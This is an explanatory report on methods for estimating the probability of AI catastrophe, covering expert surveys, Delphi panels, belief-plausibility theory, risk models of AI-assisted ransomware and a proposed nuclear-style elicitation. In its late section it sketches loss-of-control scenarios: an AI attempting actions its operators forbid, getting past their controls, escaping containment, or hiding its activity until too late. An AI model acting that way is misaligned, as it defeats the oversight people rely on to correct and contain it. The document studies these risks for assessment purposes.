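The organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The main question, which had no time limit, was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

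The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across the combined answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

A year earlier, the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%, so the median doubled while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents moves from one to the other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. According to the journal version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording, so the median was already 10% or more for at least one wording.

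With a response rate of 10%, the survey's mean of 18% could be far from the mean for everyone invited. The views of the researchers who did not reply are unknown, but if their answers had averaged 5%, the overall mean would have been about 6%. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The survey's organisers think it probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

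An email survey this large also leaves no room for the training, private interviews and feedback that the nuclear panels received. But the NUREG-1150 committee worried that replacing one or two panel members could change a result, and a survey with 1,580 respondents has the advantage of avoiding that problem.

### A Delphi panel on 24 risks

The study by Saeri and colleagues, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, is closer to nuclear practice. In late 2025 they ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts included academics, policymakers, staff of government AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies.

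For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. A catastrophic outcome could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a harm such as the civilisation-wide collapse of democratic norms or privacy.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. Among the five most severe risks, the highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. If governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the panel still put five above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

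The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the 21.5%. The interval describes how precisely the sample estimates the average answer, not the spread of the experts' individual answers, which could be much wider.

The definition of a catastrophe is much of the reason the figures are high. It counts a million deaths and $100 billion in damage as equally severe, or $100,000 per death. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, but few people would consider it as severe as an event that kills a million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

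According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, most risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. The paper itself more cautiously calls 10% a descriptive reference level and warns that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below that level. The more cautious reading seems right, because a 10% chance of losing $100 billion calls for quite a different response from a 10% chance of a million deaths.

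The probabilities of the 24 risks also cannot be added up, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 of the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure. A nuclear risk assessment avoids this problem by defining accident sequences that do not overlap and adding their frequencies.

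### How the wording changes the answer

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel several questions about AI catastrophe. The panel is a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the institute surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the results.

One question was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Together, the two expert medians imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

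That is less than the 21.5% that the Delphi panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone over about the same period, even though the Delphi study's threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The Delphi panel's figure may be higher partly because it also counted intangible harms and damage that builds up gradually. Saeri and colleagues reported means, which a few high answers can raise, while the institute reported medians. The two groups of experts may also hold different views.

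Another question was about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The experts answered it under two assumptions about AI progress. If progress is slow, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and if it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
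|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This panel's 2% and 10% estimates for the century each assume a different scenario, so quoting either as its overall estimate would be wrong. The overall estimate also depends on how likely rapid progress is. If the two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities, it would be 6%.

The AI Impacts figure is also 10%, but it refers to a different event. An expert who thinks AI will probably take control from humans without killing many of them could, without contradiction, give a high probability in answer to the AI Impacts question and a low probability in answer to this one.

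The yearly risk implied by a forecast depends on its time limit. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance of catastrophe works out to about 2.1% per year over five years, 1% per year over a decade, and 0.14% per year if the deadline is 2100. The AI Impacts question has no time limit, so its answers can't be converted into a yearly rate like those in nuclear risk assessments.

Forecasts can depend on differences in wording that ought not to matter. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When asked instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, they gave 2098. One would expect the two dates to be close, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The 56-year gap suggests that wording could also change estimates of the probability of extinction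 by a large factor.

Comparisons across different groups are harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% on a slightly changed version of the AI Impacts question. They chose from ranges such as 40–60% instead of writing down a number. But they had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, and they answered more than two years after the researchers in the 2023 survey, so the format may have had little to do with the gap between the two groups.

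### Averaging 0.001 and 0.25

For the sceptical and concerned groups, the arithmetic pool of the probabilities of existential catastrophe is (0.001 + 0.25) / 2, or about 0.126 (roughly one in eight). The geometric pool is √(0.001 × 0.25), or about 0.016 (about one in 63).

The concerned group's estimate accounts for almost all of the arithmetic pool. That pool is still easier to defend here, because the groups seem to have two different views of the world, and one of those views may be roughly correct.

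But the arithmetic pool also depends heavily on whom the organisers invite. A panel with three concerned members for every sceptic would have a mean of 0.188, and a panel with the reverse ratio would have a mean of 0.063. The median, which the Forecasting Research Institute usually reports, would be 0.25 for the first panel and 0.001 for the second. A median limits the effect of a single extreme answer, but when a panel splits into two camps it reflects only the larger one. Publishing the two groups' estimates separately, as the institute did, is more informative than any of these averages.

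### The case against asking for a probability

Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that some of this disagreement comes from asking for a probability at all. A single probability combines chance with ignorance, and he thinks ignorance is much the larger part for AI catastrophe.

His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. If someone asks how likely a star is, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. If they ask how strongly the evidence supports a star, 1/6 is more sensible, since you know of only one star among six faces. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might answer 4/6, because the three unseen faces could all have stars too.

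In Glenn Shafer's 1976 theory of evidence, the 1/6 is the belief in a star and the 4/6 is its plausibility. Belief measures the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. Lohn proposes describing an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which is 1/3 for the die.

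The concerned group's 0.25 is consistent with many triplets. An expert who gives [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and thinks there is a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. An expert who gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way, and the plausibility of a catastrophe is 0.997. A policymaker might respond to the first expert by trying to prevent the catastrophe and to the second by funding more research.

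The two groups could even agree about the evidence for a catastrophe. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' probability of 0.001, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the concerned group's 0.25. The first number, belief in a catastrophe, is the same in both, but the sceptics would have much more evidence against one. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups meant this, and he thinks their stated reasons suggest that their beliefs differed too, but he argues that nobody can tell from the probabilities alone. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

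Combining several experts' judgments is more difficult. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The combined result depends on how the analyst interprets the remaining 85% and 80%, and on the rule for handling conflict between the judgments. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory combinations and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance.

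| How the analyst treats the rest | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| As certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| As certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As certainty of no catastrophe, with each expert 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As certainty of no catastrophe, with each expert 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

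For comparison, the arithmetic and geometric averages of 15% and 20% are both about 17%. Both rules in the table also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but people who study AI risk mostly read the same papers. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests a form of geometric pooling instead.

He admits that the rules can lead to paradoxes. In a well-known example by Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Dempster's rule discards every combination in which the doctors disagree, so the combined result is that the patient certainly has a tumour.

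Lohn's formula for turning a triplet into a probability has a similar problem. He suggests that the concerned group may have meant [0.25, 0, 0.75], meaning some evidence for a catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance. But the formula, C / (C + N), then gives a probability of 1, however weak the evidence for a catastrophe is.

### The reply from subjective probability

A defender of subjective probability would point to the decisions that people have to make. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) argue that setting priorities and trading one risk against another require numbers. If you are offered a bet on the half-known die, with a belief of 1/6 and a plausibility of 4/6, you should accept if the bet is worth taking at any chance of winning above 1/6 and refuse if it needs a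 chance above 4/6. Between these limits, you can't decide from the two measures alone. With Lohn's triplet of [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] for the concerned group, the limits are 0.001 and 0.997, so nearly every real decision would fall between them.

Beard and colleagues also point out that people who state subjective probabilities have to give their reasons, which others can then challenge. This partly answers Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and that predictions of AI extinction are not. No operating record could test the pipe-break panel's figure of 1 in 34 million per year either, but engineers can test its claims about how cracks grow in steel. Defenders of a probability of AI catastrophe need similarly testable claims, which a survey that collects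 only a number doesn't provide.

Probability can also express ignorance. Someone who has seen all six faces of a die, two of them with stars, gives a 1/3 probability of rolling a star. Someone who has seen only three faces, one of them with a star, may give the same estimate, but would change it after seeing a fourth. Nuclear analysts represent this kind of uncertainty by putting a distribution over an unknown frequency. Lohn accepts that distributions are better than single numbers, but objects that they impose a shape that the evidence rarely justifies. The classical model supports his objection, because a different tail shape changed a small probability by a factor of nearly 30,000.

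Lohn describes his alternatives, belief and plausibility, as further attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and thinks they might be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. Beard and colleagues would rather improve how researchers obtain probabilities. They complain that people who study existential risk still often cite estimates from badly applied methods when better ones exist, and they recommend wider use of Delphi studies and structured elicitation.

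The two positions are closer than they sound, since Lohn would keep the probability question and add others. Lohn says that *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025), the journal version of the study of the concerned and sceptical groups, also supports giving more weight to alternative frameworks, including his. He knows of no one who has yet applied belief and plausibility to AI risk. Researchers could do so cheaply by adding his two questions to an existing survey, and the answers would show whether concerned and sceptical experts disagree more about the evidence for a catastrophe or the evidence against one.

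## Models that split AI risk into steps and elicit each one

A few research groups estimate AI risk step by step, as nuclear analysts do for reactor accidents. Their most detailed models estimate yearly losses from computer crime, not the probability of a catastrophe, but have many of the problems that a model of catastrophe would have.

### Listing hazards without a list of parts

A fault tree for a reactor starts from a known set of pumps, valves and pipes. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts can't break modern AI systems into known parts like this, because their inner workings are shaped by training rather than designed piece by piece. An AI system may also find ways of meeting its objective that its designers did not foresee. They compare this to a traditional risk assessor having to model a control system whose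 logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

Their framework, PRA for AI, therefore starts from features of the whole system, which they call aspects. These fall into four groups: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (such as the system's tools and access) and impact domains (the areas of life where harm could occur). Assessors work through the aspects and ask how each could contribute to harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessors also ask how aspects interact, which of them could be a bottleneck, and what harm could come from competence as well as from incompetence. For example, a hypothetical system that gives advice on medicines could do harm by giving wrong answers, or by giving correct answers to someone who wants to poison another person.

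A systematic list should stop assessors from looking only at the dangers people already talk about, but it can't guarantee that they find everything. The NUREG-1150 team had complete drawings of its five plants and still left out sabotage and accidents during shutdown.

Assessors then trace pathways forward from an aspect to the damage it might cause in society, much as in an event tree, and backward from a kind of damage to the aspects that would make it possible, much as in a fault tree. To assess whether a system might gain unauthorised access to sensitive information, for example, they first work out the possible routes in theory and then use test results to see which ones the system can exploit.

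For each risk, the assessors use scales with reference examples to choose a likelihood band and a severity band, each typically an order of magnitude wide. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the bands into a report card for the system. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because they think precise probabilities can't be estimated when there are few or no past cases.

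That seems right, but the bands widen quickly along a pathway. If an assessor puts each of three successive steps between 1% and 10%, the chance of the whole sequence could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Choosing the bands also still takes good judgment. Someone who fills in the workbook alone is much like the technical integrator in a Level 1 SSHAC study, and a different assessor might choose different bands.

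### From ransomware gangs to yearly losses

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put numbers on the steps. The team, led by researchers at the organisation SaferAI, built nine models of how criminals or states might use AI in cyberattacks. Each model calculates the expected losses per year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

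A panel of human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. In that scenario, criminal gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom.

The team first estimated a baseline, the losses if AI gave the gangs no significant help. Nobody counts such gangs, so the team started from a rough figure of 700 criminal partners of the main ransomware operators. It assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size and that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of this size, which left 80. It then assumed that 40% of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, which left 32, and that 29% of the 32 got in by the route in the scenario. That gives about 10 gangs, with a 90% range from 1 to 40.

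The team estimated a realistic limit of about 150 attempts per gang per year from the staff time that an attack takes, and about 350 attempts from past attacks. It compromised on 200, with a 90% range from 75 to 500, although 200 is above the staff-time limit. With 10 gangs, the baseline is about 2,000 attempts per year.

To estimate the probability of success, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting in or moving from one computer to the next. The model includes only the tactics an attack needs. It calculates the probability of success by multiplying together each tactic's probability of working, given that the previous one worked.

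Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists the team approached then estimated how AI would change these figures. The team described the AI's capability using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For each task, the experts assumed the gangs had an AI that could solve it and all the easier ones, then estimated quantities such as how many gangs there would be.

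Each expert had to answer 50 questions, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the true value lay between those two, and their reasons. The experts answered on their own, discussed the results in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and answered again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, justifies expert elicitation as nuclear analysts do, by arguing that experts can supply probabilities where data are lacking.

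An error in the baseline probably carries over into the experts' answers, as with the pipe-break panel's base cases. That panel could compare its base cases with operating records and fracture models, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link a benchmark score to any quantity in their model. Their experts therefore had to guess how success on a hacking puzzle translates to real crime. Neither benchmark covers skills such as deceiving employees, which matter in some of the other scenarios.

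Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate at all five levels of difficulty. An interviewer like those in NUREG-1150 would probably have asked about both.

To combine the answers, the team fitted a distribution to each one and ran many simulations. Each run picked one of the nine experts at random, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. The experts therefore had equal weight, as in NUREG-1150.

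*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports some of the experts' final medians, including 30 gangs and 400 attempts per gang for an AI that can solve even the hardest of the chosen tasks. Multiplying these gives 12,000 attempts per year, six times the baseline, before any change in the probability of success or the damage. The product of two medians is only a rough guide to the median of the product. Murray and colleagues found that the mean of the distribution for total losses lay above its 75th percentile, so a minority of very high outcomes accounted for much of the expected loss.

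Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The model assumes that the gangs have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that companies don't improve their defences in response. Experts also have to estimate the average damage per attack, which they can hardly do if a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. They suggest modelling these extreme cases separately, and these are the cases that matter for catastrophic risk.

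### Language models in place of experts

The human study took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked the answers for implausible ones.

They also ran the language model on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the panel. Its probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, and the panel's estimated increase in total losses was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

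In two of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 appeared to reduce the losses, partly because the language model estimated that AI tools would hinder very skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the language model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges, and that this alone lowered the average. For unbounded quantities, they used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. In a simplified example, a range from 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10 has a mean of 13.5. If the language model keeps the 10 but narrows the range to 8 to 12, the mean falls to 10. If all four factors in the risk model shrank in this proportion, the expected losses would fall by 70% without any change in the most likely values.

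Lorenz and Fritz tested language models as estimators more thoroughly, though Fritz also co-authored the cyber study, so this is not a fully independent check. They prompted a language model to play five experts with different backgrounds ("personas") and a mediator who summarised the first round of answers for the second. They mainly used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the personas on questions with known answers. They showed the personas how well various AI systems had done on a cybersecurity benchmark, withheld one system's result, and asked for an estimate of its success rate. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, the estimates were little better than noise, so the models had been using what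 they knew about the systems.

The personas' ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz had not asked for ranges with a stated probability, and they warn against treating the ranges as calibrated. The test is also fairly easy, because a success rate must lie between 0 and 100% and the personas had access to the results of similar systems.

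Next they repeated three human studies with language models. In an earlier study of how much AI helps people write malware, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5. On the ransomware scenario, both language models again gave probabilities close to the human experts', but not counts. The table shows the final medians for the most capable AI.

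| | Gangs | Attempts per gang per year | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. The two language models' estimates differ by a factor of 19, although their written reasons include the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given lower counts than the human experts, while Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were far above theirs, so an analyst can't apply one standard correction to all language models.

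The third study was an elicitation on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, the language models' medians were about 65 mm and the human experts' median was 120 mm. For 2300, the two language models differed by a factor of 2.6.

The most instructive error concerned the ransom. The experts' worksheet said that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The human experts thought the question asked how much a victim pays when they do pay. Four of the five personas on each language model instead started from 30% of $550,000, which is $165,000. The wording allowed either reading. But if another step in the risk model already includes the 30%, the lower figure counts it twice and understates ransom losses by a factor of more than three. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the question more clearly, every persona started within 6% of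 $550,000.

The second round made the error worse in one panel. The only Claude Opus 4.1 persona with the intended reading had answered $575,000. After a summary showed that the others were much lower, it moved to $275,000 because it was an outlier. Designers of human panels worry about this kind of false consensus. The written reasons of the Claude Opus 4.1 personas showed no sign of the misreading. Lorenz and Fritz found it by comparing the answers with the human panel's and then reading the models' longer reasoning records. They could not have made that comparison for the eight scenarios without a human panel.

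Five personas also provide much less independent judgment than five experts. On the ransomware questions, estimates from different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the mediator's summary. Estimates from the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat disagreement between language models and the first-round spread as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel.

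They concede that none of their tests can prove the estimates right, because the quantities a risk model needs have no observable true value. They have also covered only two subjects. But the method costs almost nothing to repeat. Running the ransomware study on GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and $11. An analyst could use it to test the wording of every question before a human panel meets, which seems worthwhile given the ransom question.

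### How multiplying the steps can mislead

The overall estimate can be badly wrong even if the estimate for every step is sound. Suppose an attack needs four steps, and an analyst thinks each step's probability of success is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5, which averages 0.255. If her uncertainties about the four steps are independent, the average probability that the whole attack succeeds is 0.255<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.004.

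But one unknown could affect all four steps, such as how well the AI performs on real computer networks. Then the four probabilities are either all 0.01 or all 0.5, and the average for the whole attack is (0.01<sup>4</sup> + 0.5<sup>4</sup>) / 2, or about 0.031. That is more than seven times the result for independent steps, although the analyst's beliefs about each step are the same.

The analyst doesn't know the probability of each step, and learning one of them would change her mind about the others. Asking how likely a step is if the previous one has worked does not solve this, because that question covers a different dependence, in which an early success in an attack makes a later one easier.

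The simulations by Murray and colleagues account for links between steps that come from disagreement between experts, but not for links within an expert's own uncertainty. Suppose one expert gives 0.01 for each of four steps and another gives 0.5 for each. Because each run uses a single expert's answers, the simulation correctly gives 0.031, whereas averaging the two experts at each step and then multiplying would give 0.004. But if both experts consider 0.01 and 0.5 equally likely at every step, the simulation draws each step separately and gives 0.004, even if both would say that the probabilities are either all low or all high.

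Murray and colleagues point out that holding the AI's benchmark score fixed also accounts for some of the dependence between steps, since a more capable AI helps with many steps at once. But the largest unknown is probably what a given score means for real attacks, and it is common to all the steps.

The baseline number of gangs has the opposite problem. The team got the low end of its range, 1 gang, by setting three uncertain shares to low values together. If each low value was a 5% quantile, and the shares were independent and about equally uncertain, the result would be roughly the 0.2% quantile. The range from 1 to 40 is then too wide, unless the three shares tend to be low together. The model therefore treats uncertain quantities as moving together in one part and as independent in another.

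Dependence can also lower a total. If an attacker can use two methods that each work 30% of the time, at least one works 51% of the time when they are independent, but only 30% when the same defence stops both.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. One remedy is a copula, a function that sets how strongly several quantities move together without changing the distribution of each. Experts who already have 50 questions to answer would then also have to estimate the strength of every link, and those questions are harder.

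### Are narrow questions worth it?

The developers of the cyber models say that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about, and that a group agrees on them more readily. Separate answers also show where people disagree. A critic who expects 175 gangs instead of 30 can change that one figure and recalculate the losses, which isn't possible with a single figure for the whole risk.

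It is less clear that splitting the risk into steps makes the total more accurate. If experts agree on every step but would give very different totals when asked directly, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the analysts have settled that question for them by choosing the model. In the European exercise with eight teams, much of the disagreement came from the choice of model, and a single team using one model would not have noticed it.

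A product of separate estimates also leaves out whatever the analysts did not build in. If AI doubled the probability of success, crime would be more profitable and more gangs might take it up. Companies might respond by spending more on defence or by using AI to find their own flaws first. An expert asked directly about next year's losses would take at least some of this into account. But two experts answering that broad question may have different scenarios in mind, and nobody would know. The developers are unsure whether narrow questions still help once they combine the answers.

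Nuclear models have an advantage here, because physics determines many of the links between their steps. One of the NUREG-1150 experts on the hot leg also estimated the answer both directly and step by step, and the two results were close. Making the same comparison for the ransomware model would require asking each of the nine experts only one more question.

### What regulators and developers ask for

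The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies with the most advanced models to estimate and model the systemic risks of those models using "state of the art" methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code does not define these methods, and there was still no consensus on what they are in September 2026. The code thus leaves open whether a company has to produce numbers like those in the ransomware model. Jackson and colleagues say much the same about California's law SB 53 and the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

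Touzet and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that the risk estimates AI companies publish mostly measure what their systems can do. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A company can test for that without estimating how many people would try, how often they would succeed or how many deaths would result. A model like the ransomware one uses this kind of test result as an input.

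Touzet and colleagues suggest, as one option, that regulators require companies to model their risks, have independent experts audit the models, and compare the results with preset limits on tolerable risk. This would bring AI regulation close to nuclear practice. But with present methods, a company's estimate could fall above or below such a limit depending on which language model estimated the number of gangs.

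## What a nuclear-style elicitation of AI catastrophe would require

No published study appears to have applied either the SSHAC procedure or the classical model to AI catastrophe. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) recommended wider use of expert elicitation, and Touzet and colleagues list calibrated expert judgment among the methods that AI risk modellers still have to develop. Nobody seems to have designed such a study in detail, but taking one event through the stages of a nuclear elicitation shows what it would involve.

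### Defining the event and the steps that lead to it

"People lose control of an AI system before 2036 and it causes mass death" is too vague an event to have a probability. A more precise version might require that an AI system does something its operators try to stop, that they fail to stop it for at least a week, and that its actions kill at least a million people within a year. Two people who read a full history of the next decade should then agree on whether the event happened.

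Even this wording has gaps, so the organisers would need several drafts. It excludes terrorists who stay in charge of their AI, which is probably intended. But it also excludes an AI that hides what it is doing until it is too late for anyone to try to stop it, and many people who worry about loss of control have that case in mind.

The questions should also measure severity by deaths alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard on which language models forecast disasters. Some of the dashboard's questions treat 100,000 deaths and $220 billion of damage as equally severe. The Delphi panel defined catastrophe in a similar way. Experts who answer such a question may be thinking of very different events.

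The definition also has to state which safeguards the experts should assume. Rowe and Beard point out that a high estimate may lead people to reduce the risk, which would make the estimate too high. For the Zion plant, NUREG-1150 estimated the risk both with and without the repairs the owner had agreed to make. An AI panel could likewise give one probability for present safeguards and another for a specified set of improvements.

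The sequence model could start with four steps:

1. A developer builds an AI system that could kill a million people.
2. The system attempts something its operators would forbid.
3. It gets past their controls.
4. Nobody contains it in time.

If an expert gives these steps probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened, the probability of all four happening is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Experts could propose other ways to split the problem, as they did for NUREG-1150, and the analysts could keep each version as a branch of a logic tree.

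Nuclear analysts estimate accidents per reactor-year and multiply by the number of reactors. AI has no equally clear unit to count. A single model may run as a million copies, which all share its flaws. Counting each copy as a separate chance of disaster would greatly overstate the risk, but counting them all as one would ignore that they work in different places under different controls. Asking experts about each new generation of models might be a workable compromise.

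### Choosing and training the panel

Each step needs different specialists. Someone who studies how AI systems break rules may know little about containing an epidemic, so several small panels would probably work better than one large one.

Staff at the leading AI companies know things that nobody has published, but they also have money at stake. Kotra and colleagues report that critics faulted the Department of Energy for relying almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors at Yucca Mountain, with little or no outside review. SSHAC's separation of roles would help by letting company researchers present data and argue for their theories, while people without a financial interest decide how much weight each theory deserves.

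Training is the easiest stage to copy. The NUREG-1150 experts had half a day of instruction and a quiz. An AI panel could practise on old forecasting questions about AI and see at once how many of its ranges were too narrow. It could not practise on catastrophes, but the nuclear panels had no such practice either.

### Testing the experts on AI forecasts

The classical model needs calibration questions, and AI offers plenty of material for them. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 had known outcomes by 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses another set of forecasts, from a survey about a single year.

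However, anyone qualified to sit on the panel would probably already know the answers to these questions. The organisers could instead score forecasts the experts recorded before the outcomes were known, or ask about results due within a few months. They could also ask AI companies and government testing institutes for unpublished results.

The tournament shows what such a test might reveal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

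| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying each group's four figures gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, but this wrongly treats the results as independent, when one mistake about the pace of AI would produce all four misses. Cooke's accuracy score also assumes independent questions, so a test made up mostly of AI benchmarks would penalize that one mistake many times.

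The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 32 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. An expert's errors on one technology are therefore a poor guide to whether the expert will overestimate or underestimate another, which is a good reason to take the calibration questions from the experts' own field.

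Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who knows nothing about AI but always predicts no change will score well on such questions and will also give a low probability of catastrophe.

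Accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with estimates of long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*. But this may be because people with typical views find other people's views easier to predict.

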